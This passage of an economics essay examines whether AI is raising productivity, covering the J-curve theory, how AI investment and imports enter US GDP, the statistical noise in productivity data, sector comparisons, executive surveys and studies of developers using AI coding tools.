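A later study, *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), finds early productivity gains rather than an initial dip. According to Long's (2026) summary, *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, productivity grew roughly one percentage point a year faster at firms that invested more in AI. Babina and colleagues trace the gains to AI-skilled jobs that build organisation capital, which is firm-specific knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. They measure this capital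 using job descriptions.

This supports half of the theory. The asset that Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred from share prices seems to exist, and some of the measured gain is a return on it. But these firms improved without an initial decline. Their faster growth also doesn't necessarily mean the economy is growing faster, because a firm can grow by taking customers from its competitors. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) makes this point about earlier research on AI investment.

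Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, reports that among 809 US banks, return on equity (profit relative to the owners' capital) fell by 4.28 percentage points after a bank adopted generative AI. Kikuchi explains the fall as a J-curve, but I don't think the study supports this. It measures profits, not productivity, it dates adoption from mentions of AI in company filings, and its own timeline shows profits falling before adoption. Kikuchi had also predicted a larger fall at large banks, because their computer systems are older and more complicated. The fall was instead four times as large at small banks, and he attributed this to economies of scale.

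Surveys of executives give a third kind of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives about AI and found a new version of the Solow paradox. According to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, executives report larger productivity gains from AI than are implied by the changes in revenue and employment they attribute to it. The column suggests that the extra output is still to come or takes the form of better quality. Executives may also be overestimating what AI has done for them.

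The same survey gives a reason to doubt that firms are making much hidden investment. Baslandze and colleagues found that AI use at most firms was widespread but shallow, and consisted mainly of paying for subscriptions. A firm that buys its staff access to a chatbot and changes nothing else has made hardly any of the investment that a J-curve requires. Its productivity might be flat because it has done little with AI.

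### Whether the theory can fail

Critics of the J-curve object that its supporters can explain any result with it, reading a fall in productivity as a sign that firms are investing and a rise as the return on that investment. The economists who proposed it have sometimes encouraged this reading, for example by claiming in MIT Sloan Management Review that slow growth does not predict future growth. Syverson wrote in 2026 that even persistently slow growth alongside broad use of AI would not show that AI was having no effect. He and his co-authors had found that, for earlier technologies, productivity growth could be understated for well over a decade.

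Economists have also disagreed about where on the curve the economy is now. Imas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that we may be on the way down. Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, said in February 2026 that the United States was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said the same month that there might be a J-curve for AI, and added, "Maybe not." By August, Syverson thought it was too early to say where on the curve we were.

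The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. That doesn't make him wrong, and he cautioned that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend. A bigger difficulty is that the US figures show no dip before the supposed harvest. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022 and stayed higher while firms were increasing their AI spending fastest, which is when measured growth should suffer most under the J-curve theory. Actual growth in that period may have been even faster than measured. If the harvest has started, the 2.7 percent overstates how much more efficient the economy has become.

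I think the objection is a fair criticism of how people often use the J-curve, but not of the theory itself, because the formula limits how much growth unrecorded investment can hide. In the firm with 100 workers, hiding one percentage point of growth every year means moving one more worker each year from ordinary work to redesign. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so it would need another 1.6 million people doing such work each year, or consultants to do it for them. Hiding five points a year, the low end of what some enthusiasts predict, would take 8 million more people each year, reaching 40 million, a quarter of the workforce, by the fifth year. Labour surveys and company accounts would show a change of that size, even if GDP did not.

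If recorded capital is constant and the unrecorded asset doesn't wear out, unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while its own growth rate exceeds the asset's annual return. The two corrections in the formula then combine into j·(r − g_J), where r is that return. If unrecorded investment rises from zero by the same amount every year and the asset earns 10 percent, measured growth returns to its old rate after ten years and is higher from then on. With a return of 50 percent, that takes two years. Someone who believes that reorganising around AI is extremely profitable therefore can't also use the J-curve to explain a decade of flat figures, unless firms keep speeding up the reorganisation.

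Early adopters offer a more direct test. If the theory is right, firms that reorganised first should pull ahead first, and those that spent most on training and redesign should eventually gain most. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* cautions against assuming that weak early results will always be followed by gains. The evidence is mixed for manufacturers that used AI by 2017. Young firms pulled ahead, but the average firm had barely started to recover by 2021, and the performance data end in 2022. If these manufacturers still haven't overtaken similar firms by the late 2020s, it would be much more likely that their early losses were not an investment in later gains.

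Brynjolfsson has made a testable forecast for the whole economy. He bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year over the 2020s, as geekway recounts in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson could win for reasons unrelated to the J-curve, because weak hiring can also raise output per hour. If he loses, he could still argue that the gains are delayed, but he would also have to show that firms were spending more on reorganisation each year.

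## Where AI appears in the national accounts

Buying the equipment that runs AI shows up strongly in GDP, but reorganising a firm around AI barely does. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out that the US accounts have no line item for AI. Economists therefore can't look up how much AI adds to US growth and have to follow each kind of AI spending into the category where statisticians put it. The rules for building AI differ a great deal from the rules for using it.

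### From data centres to chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes the main ways AI enters the national accounts. The table below follows their scheme. Each payment is $100, and nothing is imported unless noted.

| Activity | How statisticians treat it | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A construction firm builds a data centre | Investment | +$100 |
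| A cloud company buys servers, with $70 of the cost going abroad | $100 of investment minus $70 of imports | +$30 |
| An AI firm rents computing power to train a model | Investment in research and development | +$100 |
| A household subscribes to a chatbot | Consumption | +$100 |
| A foreign firm rents computing power in a US data centre | Exports | +$100 |
| A US firm pays for AI services to use in its own work | Intermediate input | None, unless the firm's own output changes |
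| A household uses a free chatbot | No household purchase | None |

The treatment of business use matters most, because many people expect AI's largest effects to be in firms. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a paper by economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that it sells for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI firm's value added and $75 is the software company's. The $25 may understate AI's contribution, because the generator might have halved the time the work took. Any such gain goes into the software company's profits, where statisticians can't separate it from everything else.

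In another of their examples, a telephone company develops its own AI customer-service software. Statisticians add $100 to GDP ($50 for the research and $50 for the software), although the company has sold nothing. If the company had instead paid $100 in short-term subscriptions for an equivalent service, GDP would not have changed unless the company's own output had. So if companies switch from building AI to renting it, measured investment could fall even though their customers notice no difference.

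### Why so much of the equipment drops out

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre costs about $4.5 million for each server rack it contains. The rack, with its Nvidia chips, accounts for $3 million of that, and the rest goes mostly on the building, power supply, cooling and land. If the cloud company imports the rack and buys everything else from American producers, GDP rises by about $1.4 million, or 31 percent of the spending. (The $120,000 for land doesn't count, because nobody produced the land.)

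An imported server doesn't reduce GDP, because statisticians subtract only the value of imports they have already counted in investment. When economists speak of a "drag" from AI imports, they mean this subtraction.

According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that AI-related goods made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. He estimated that without the AI boom the goods trade deficit would have been about $200 billion smaller.

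Part of the price of an imported server reflects US output. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but firms in Asia make them, and the servers are often assembled in Asia or Mexico. The price a US cloud company pays for a server assembled in Mexico therefore includes Nvidia's profit. US statisticians should count that profit as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that they may not capture all of it. If they miss some, subtracting the full price of the server as an import understates US output.

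### How much AI investment has added to growth

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates AI's contribution to GDP growth in percentage points. It multiplies the real growth of software, data centres, power facilities and computers by each one's share of GDP, adds up the results, and subtracts the contribution of net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the results for two recent quarters. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, by Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the St. Louis Fed, measures the contribution of AI-related investment for most of 2025. O'Trakoun (2026) of the Richmond Fed puts their estimate at 0.97 percentage points in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*.

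| Period | Estimate | Points added before subtracting imports | Points added after subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | Carpinelli and colleagues | Over 1 | 0.3 |
| 2025, second quarter | Carpinelli and colleagues | | 0.6 |
| 2025, third quarter | Carpinelli and colleagues | | 0.2 |
| 2025, first three quarters | Rubinton and Patro | 0.97 | |
| 2025, fourth quarter | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.14 |
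| 2026, first quarter | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.73 |

After subtracting imports, AI investment added an average of about 0.4 percentage points to growth over the five quarters, although the two teams count slightly different things. Before subtracting imports, it added about one point. In the first three quarters of 2025, consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points, more each time than AI investment did after subtracting imports. Before subtracting them, AI investment added more than consumer spending in the first quarter. The common claim that AI drove nearly all US growth was therefore exaggerated.

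The net figures are volatile partly because firms can import equipment in one quarter and install it in another. In the first quarter of 2025, imports of computers grew at an annual rate of 236 percent while investment in them grew at 104 percent. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that importers were stocking up that quarter ahead of new tariffs. Statisticians should count a server in a warehouse as inventory, which is included in GDP but not in these estimates of AI investment. The net contribution therefore looks too small when equipment arrives and too large when firms install it, so an average over a year or more is a better guide than any one quarter.

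Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in the third quarter of 2026 differ widely. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, credited AI with much of the 3.4 percent annual rate first reported. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised that rate to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been higher than first estimated. But the economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), calculated that imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. His calculation left out the construction of data centres and power stations.

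Analysts at the firm Eyler estimated that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from US GDP growth in the third quarter, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). The investment that those imports went into added a similar amount, so the newspaper was wrong to conclude that spending on AI was holding American growth back.

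### Why published estimates differ

Torsten Slok of Apollo estimated in November 2026 that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent U.S. growth. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) doesn't specify the quarter or whether he subtracted imports. He probably didn't, because his figure is close to the Fed economists' 1.18 points for early 2026 before subtracting imports and well above their 0.73 points after.

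Imports cause the largest disagreements, but economists also disagree about what to count as AI. Carpinelli and colleagues count all information-processing equipment and software, which includes ordinary office computers and accounting programs. Including software matters especially because firms spend about three times as much on it as on computers. Soto and colleagues mention the alternative of projecting the pre-2023 trend and counting only the spending above it. That removes most ordinary computing, but the projection becomes less reliable every year. Their own estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out communication equipment, some of which connects servers inside data centres.

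Even economists who subtract imports do so differently. The published trade figures don't show which imported computers went to businesses and which to households, so Soto and colleagues estimate the business share from the general mix of imports. If capital goods make up 60 percent of capital and consumer goods imports combined, they subtract about 60 percent of the growth in computer imports. The true business share is probably higher because data centres buy so many servers. If so, their method subtracts too little and overstates AI's net contribution.

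Chinn's chart shows growth over one quarter, whereas most headlines convert quarterly growth to an annual rate, which is roughly four times as large. A contribution of 0.3 points on his chart would be about 1.2 points in the Fed economists' figures.

None of these calculations shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, although they were 4 percent of GDP. Fortune (2025) reports that he didn't think growth would have been almost zero without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown faster. Baker similarly points out that some businesses could not find construction workers because data centres had hired them. Spending on structures other than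 data centres had been falling since the start of 2025.

Other effects could make the accounting contribution an underestimate. Baker attributes much of the growth in consumption to gains in share prices, which are due in large part to enthusiasm about AI. Workers who build data centres also add to consumption by spending their wages. The accounting contribution could therefore be higher or lower than the true effect, and nobody has a precise way to tell which.

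### A slump in building could hide a rise in use

Investment adds to GDP growth only while investment is increasing. A country that spends $600 billion on data centres every year has a higher GDP than it would without them, but after the first year the spending adds nothing to growth. Growth in business use of AI has no direct effect on GDP growth.

In a hypothetical economy with a GDP of $30 trillion, firms spend $600 billion on AI data centres one year and $400 billion the next, with half going to imports each year. Domestic production for data centres falls by $100 billion, which takes 0.33 percentage points off GDP growth. In the second year, businesses also double their purchases of AI services from $100 billion to $200 billion. Unless those services help produce at least $100 billion of extra final output, GDP growth will be lower in the year that AI use doubled, and someone who followed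 only GDP could easily conclude that AI was failing.

Growth in AI investment is also weak evidence that the technology is useful. Statisticians count a data centre as investment when a firm builds it, whether or not anybody later rents its computers. EconoTimes reports a Federal Reserve comparison with the telecoms boom of the 1990s, which left fibre-optic cables with little productive use. Because GDP doesn't subtract depreciation, firms that replace obsolete chips every few years keep adding to GDP even if their total computing capacity stays the same.

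Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI use to show up in GDP sooner than this suggests. They calculate that a rack costing $4.5 million to install and about $200,000 a year to run could rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at October 2025 prices, so it would pay for itself in about a year. If data centres stay busy and sell mostly to final users, they reason, the yearly revenue will soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

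Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share of computing services goes to final rather than intermediate use, because most firms outside the AI industry are only beginning to adopt AI. This assumption is the weak point. They acknowledge that nobody has data on the split, and the final share should fall as business adoption grows. Some of the final use is also part of the AI build-out. When an AI firm rents computers to train a model, statisticians record the cost as investment in research, and the firm would probably cut that spending in the same downturn that stopped it ordering data centres.

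AI appears more clearly in exports. US exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11 percent more than a year earlier. That figure still combines AI with ordinary cloud services.

Free services add even less to measured household consumption. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, an experimental BEA study, treats free content as something people receive in exchange for accepting advertising or marketing. Counting that content would have raised GDP growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. The difference is noticeable but small, and AI can account for only part of it because the estimates cover all free content.

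### AI as a source of inflation

Investment in AI infrastructure also affects GDP through prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have also risen, and these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

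Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after decades of decline. Real investment in them grew at a rate of 37.4 percent, which implies that spending in dollars grew at about 55 percent. Roughly a third of that increase reflected higher prices. In earlier computer booms, by contrast, falling prices made real investment grow faster than spending.

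Some of the measured inflation may come from product improvements. Carollo and colleagues suggest that software prices may have risen partly because firms have added AI features. Suppose a company raises the price of its office software from $100 to $120 when it adds an AI assistant, and customers think the assistant is worth the extra $20. If statisticians adjust fully for quality, they record 20 percent more software, but if they don't adjust at all, they record the improvement as 20 percent inflation and no growth.

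Errors in measuring chip quality affect GDP less than one might expect. If statisticians underestimate how much better new servers are, they understate both real investment and real imports. For a fully imported server, the two errors cancel in GDP.

Carollo and colleagues also look at the revenue of companies that produce AI models, which has grown extremely fast and now accounts for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output (its total sales before subtracting intermediate inputs). Gross output includes sales to businesses, which cancel out of GDP, so it picks up business use that GDP misses, but it doesn't measure whether the buyers gained anything. According to the paper, most firms in mid-2026 were using AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on economy-wide productivity looked small. The recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative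 AI.

### What the categories leave out

AI activity is hard to identify in the national accounts. The US tables that trace products between industries have separate entries for three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but, as Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak note, none solely for AI. The tables count AI chips under manufacturing, models under software or research, and rented computing under data services, always mixed with other products.

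Purchases are just as hard to identify. Coyle and Poquiz found that business surveys usually combine AI with other software services, and that surveys of AI adoption record whether firms use it but not how much they spend. Two British surveys, in 2023 and 2024, each found about a fifth of firms using or testing AI. A firm with one employee trying a chatbot could give the same answer as a firm that had rebuilt its business around AI. Many companies also get AI inside products they already buy, such as Microsoft 365, so there is no separate purchase to record.

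Computing also crosses borders easily. A German manufacturer might use an American company's model on servers in Ireland, and the trade figures may not show which country supplied the computing. Coyle and Poquiz argue that this makes it hard to assign AI investment and capacity to particular countries or to tell how much a country depends on foreign systems.

AI-generated films, songs and designs could lower measured investment even if their quality is unchanged. Statisticians count a television series as an asset if it earns money for several years, and often value such assets by what they cost to make. If a studio used to spend $50 million on a series and now spends $1 million on one that viewers like equally well, statisticians using this method would record $49 million less investment. Real investment would stay the same only if the price index fell by 98 percent. Market prices could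 help in principle, but Coyle and Poquiz doubt that statisticians could agree on a unit. They ask whether a song should count by its length or its complexity, and whether a generated song should have the same value as one by Taylor Swift.

Changes in how firms work are even harder to record. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a drug company that buys legal and accounting services from firms that now use AI, and also uses AI in its own research. The tables would still show a drug company buying legal and accounting services. If the company develops drugs faster, the extra sales will eventually appear, but the tables won't link them to AI.

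The 2025 System of National Accounts lists AI as a separate type of software, which would let countries publish how much they invest in it. This wouldn't raise GDP, since statisticians already count software as investment. The new category also excludes short-term subscriptions, which remain intermediate inputs. Earlier that year, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak treated the research and software that go into AI as assets, but not AI itself.

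The new rules change GDP by counting data as an asset. Earlier rules counted databases but not the information in them. If a hospital group spends $10 million having its own staff collect and label medical scans for training AI, statisticians would now add at least $10 million to investment. The rules value data at the cost of producing it, including labour, materials and equipment, plus a mark-up for producers that sell in the market. Coyle and Poquiz object that the value of training data also depends on the models that use it. If a better model could detect cancer from the same scans, the scans would be worth more, but their recorded cost wouldn't change.

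BEA's director promised in June 2026 to publish experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). They would measure production, including data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Arora listed firms' use of AI and its effects on productivity as separate measurement problems that US statistical agencies were still working on.

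## Productivity in sectors, firms and tasks

Firms that use AI well should produce more per hour of work, however statisticians classify their AI spending. US labour productivity growth has risen from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent since mid-2022. Syverson calculates in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group that if the faster pace lasted ten years, output per person would be about 7 percent higher than on the old path.

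The latest figures are in line with that. BLS reports that productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its first estimate for that quarter alone was an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

### Why AI probably didn't start the pickup

The productivity pickup began some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI investment was still very small relative to the economy. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also date most of the pickup to before generative AI. Syverson points to changes that fit the dates better. As the United States came out of the pandemic, people changed jobs more often and started more businesses, and both can move workers to places where they produce more.

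AI could still be contributing now. Suppose the reshuffling of workers added 0.7 points to growth in 2023 and only 0.3 points in 2026, while AI's contribution rose from zero to 0.4 points. Growth would have stayed at 2.2 percent, and nobody could tell from the total that AI now accounted for part of it. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

The size of the pickup also depends on the dates chosen. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, measures productivity growth from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 and finds 2.7 percent a year, half a percentage point more than Syverson's figure. That difference is nearly as large as the acceleration itself.

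The timing argument is mainly about generative AI. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, more broadly defined, already affects official US productivity. They split the economy into an upstream sector that produces innovations and a downstream sector that uses them. In their account, AI makes the upstream sector more productive and leads downstream firms to use more intangible capital. They estimate that software and software research contributed half of the 2 percent annual growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. But that one percentage point covers all software, and firms were adding software quickly long before AI helped write it, so it is closer to an upper bound on AI's contribution through software than to an estimate of it.

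### How long a real change takes to detect

Productivity growth varies from year to year because of recessions, recoveries and measurement errors, so a few good years may be luck. Let d be the standard deviation of annual growth, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the average of T years has a standard error of d/√T. By the usual rule of thumb, a rise of Δ stands out from luck once it reaches two standard errors. Setting Δ = 2d/√T and solving for T gives

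T = (2d/Δ)².

CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* lists official annual US productivity growth of 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.53 points. With that much variation, a 0.7-point rise in average growth would take about 2.3 years to reach two standard errors. The pickup has already lasted more than four years.

Three observations can't give a precise estimate of d, however. If annual growth follows a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.3. Growth was also fairly steady in those years, which followed a large swing in measured productivity during the pandemic. Since the Second World War, the standard deviation has been roughly 1.5 points, partly because the trend itself has shifted.

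The formula also treats the old trend of 1.5 percent as exact, although it is an average of about ten noisy years. When we account for the uncertainty in that average, the condition becomes Δ = 2d·√(1/T + 1/10), and the waiting times become much longer. The last column of the table shows a rise of 2.1 percentage points, about what the most extreme forecast by Korinek, Jones and colleagues would add each year.

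| Noise (d) | Years to detect 0.7 points, old trend exact | Years to detect 0.7 points, old trend estimated | Years to detect 2.1 points, old trend estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 8.2 | 44 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 18 | Never | 2.6 |

"Never" means that the rise is smaller than the uncertainty about the 2010s average alone. With d = 1.5, two standard errors on a ten-year average come to 0.95 points, and later data cannot reduce that. A transformation on the scale that some AI companies predict would be detectable within about three years even in the noisiest case, while a respectable 0.7-point gain might take a generation to confirm.

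These waiting times assume that each year's random variation is independent of the last year's. A weak year often precedes a strong one as firms recover, which makes averages settle sooner, but a long boom or slump makes them settle later. Confirming the rise would not identify its cause. If AI accounts for 0.3 of the 0.7 points, detecting that part alone would take about 44 years with d = 1, even with an exact baseline.

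Revisions add to the uncertainty about any single quarter. According to Batten, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2025 from 3.3 to 4.1 percent. For the third quarter, the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 4.9 percent, which became 5.2 percent two months later. Newsroom America reported 1.4 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and by November the figure was 2.1 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The 3.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026 may well go up too, because BEA has since raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

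Quarterly rates also vary far more than annual ones. If productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the last two quarters grew at rates of 2.1 and 3.6 percent, then the two before them averaged about 1.3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 2.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, the earlier of those two. Either it has since lowered that estimate or productivity barely grew in the first quarter of 2026.

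In February 2026, Brynjolfsson claimed that productivity gains from AI had begun to appear, relying in large part on revised data. The Decoder reports that he used a BLS revision that lowered US job growth by about 403,000 positions. In a workforce of about 160 million, that revision raises output per worker by 0.25 percent, which is more than a third of a 0.7-point acceleration. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025. BLS later reported growth of 2.8 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which supports his claim, but only 2.2 percent from 2024 as a whole to 2025 as a whole, which looks ordinary for this decade.

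### Comparing sectors

If AI were raising productivity, productivity growth should have risen more in sectors that use it more. Comparing sectors removes the influence of anything that affects the whole economy, such as a recession, so an effect might show up sooner than in economy-wide data. Syverson multiplied each sector's annual productivity growth by its share of hours worked and calculated how much the result changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. He compared this change with the employment-weighted share of the sector's firms that had adopted AI, according to a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

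Productivity accelerated more in sectors that had adopted more AI, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. It was weak largely because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms had adopted AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson rightly admits that excluding it is "thin statistical ice", because anyone who can choose which sector to leave out after seeing the results can strengthen almost any pattern. Retail is also a poor choice to exclude because it accounted for a good part of the productivity boom from computers.

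Even a clearer correlation would have been hard to interpret. The later period begins in 2019, so about half of it precedes ChatGPT. It also includes the pandemic, which affected restaurants and software firms very differently. The adoption rate also doesn't measure how heavily firms use AI.

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function. The change will make adoption harder to track over time, because the gap between the two answers can be large and varies by industry, as the Economic Innovation Group shows. Even by the broader definition, only 17.3 percent of US businesses used AI, and more than six in ten businesses in the information sector did not.

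That sector has nevertheless had the most striking growth. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's real output per worker rose 13.70 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy. Average growth since 2010 was 7.68 percent for the sector and 1.22 percent for the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, and employs 1.8 percent of American workers.

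The information sector has a small workforce but accounts for about 7 percent of real output, based on the data behind the St. Louis Fed's chart. Its share is a little lower at current prices, since information has become relatively cheaper. In early 2024, the average worker in the sector produced about $585,000 of real output a year, four times the economy-wide average of $143,000. The sector's growth was six percentage points above its usual rate, which would add 0.3 or 0.4 points to growth in output per worker for the whole economy. The economy as a whole beat its own average by 0.95 points that year, so the sector may explain more than a third of the improvement.

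Multiplying the same six points by the sector's share of employment would give only 0.1 points. Syverson weights sectors by their share of hours, so he probably understates the contribution of information and of any other sector whose workers produce much more than average. If he had used weights based on output, his test results might have been more favourable to AI.

Even so, fast growth in information doesn't necessarily mean that AI makes the sector's workers better at their jobs. A data centre employs few people, so when AI companies rent more computing power, output per worker rises steeply even if nobody works differently. Part of the 13.70 percent is probably the AI industry's own growth, which building data centres would produce even if customers gained nothing from AI.

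Hiring, meanwhile, has been mostly in health and social care, a sector at the other extreme. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that since the end of 2023, employment in the sector has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan. Care is labour-intensive, and its output is hard to measure because patients often don't pay a market price for it. If AI helps clinics shorten waiting times or make fewer errors, much of the benefit could go unrecorded while the extra staff lower average productivity.

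### What executives report

Surveys of firms avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask directly what AI has changed. Three large surveys overlapped around the end of 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed American financial executives, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Census Bureau's adoption survey.

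| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI | Effects so far | Expected effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | About 70% of firms | Nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity over three years | Productivity up 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 executives | 59% of firms had invested in AI | Productivity up 1.8% in 2025 by executives' own estimate, 0.6% by revenue and staffing | 3.0% and 1.8% in 2026 |
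| Bonney and colleagues | Representative sample of US firms | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment | 2% had cut jobs | 22% of firms using AI within six months |

The difference between 70 and 18 percent probably comes from the wording of the questions and the kinds of firm in each sample. Most American firms are very small, and Bonney and colleagues found that large ones use AI much more. They also found that staff sometimes use AI at firms that haven't adopted it, so an executive's answer could differ from the one on an official form for the same company. Among firms that used AI, many limited it to three or fewer tasks, and two-thirds used it to help people with their work.

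The expected productivity gain of 1.4 percent over three years is modest by the standards of the public debate. It amounts to less than half a percentage point a year, and by the calculation above, a gain at that rate would take about 18 years to confirm in national data even with d = 1 and an exact baseline. Executives expected the gain to come from 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer staff, while employees in the same countries expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

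Baslandze and colleagues obtained their lower figures by subtracting the change in staff that executives attributed to AI from the change in revenue they attributed to it. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.5 percent and reduced its staff by 0.1 percent, revenue per worker rose by 0.6 percent, which was the average gain for 2025. At least three-quarters of firms had no gain by this measure. Finance had the largest gain, about 0.8 percent.

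The survey's answer choices make small effects hard to see. Executives chose among ranges such as "little to no change" and "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as zero and 3 percent. A firm that gained 0.7 percent had no range that fit. Baslandze and colleagues found that using the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints didn't close the gap between executives' own estimates and the figures based on revenue. They also note that each sector's reported gain for 2025 roughly matches its revenue-based forecast for 2026, which they take as support for the idea that the extra revenue is still to come.

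Weighted to represent the US economy, executives' forecasts implied that AI would raise productivity by 1.9 percent in 2026. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. If the executives were right, everything other than AI added only 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 points a year in the 2010s. It is much more likely that they were too optimistic or that firms' gains don't add up to an equal national gain.

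The gains at individual firms may not add up to an equal gain for the economy. Baslandze and colleagues found the largest gains at firms that invested in AI to develop products or reach customers, and weaker gains at firms that mainly wanted to cut costs. Winning customers from competitors raises a firm's revenue per worker but not the country's output. Revenue can also rise because a firm charges more. Because the researchers measured revenue rather than value added, revenue per worker would also rise if a firm passed on the cost of more expensive AI tools or other inputs to its customers.

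### From more code to more software

AI has changed programming more than any other work, and researchers can follow it closely because developers leave a detailed record of what they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to records of their use of AI tools. It compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers, before and after.

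Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive agents, which write code in response to instructions, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and software releases by 30 percent. More apps appeared, but people did not spend more time using apps overall.

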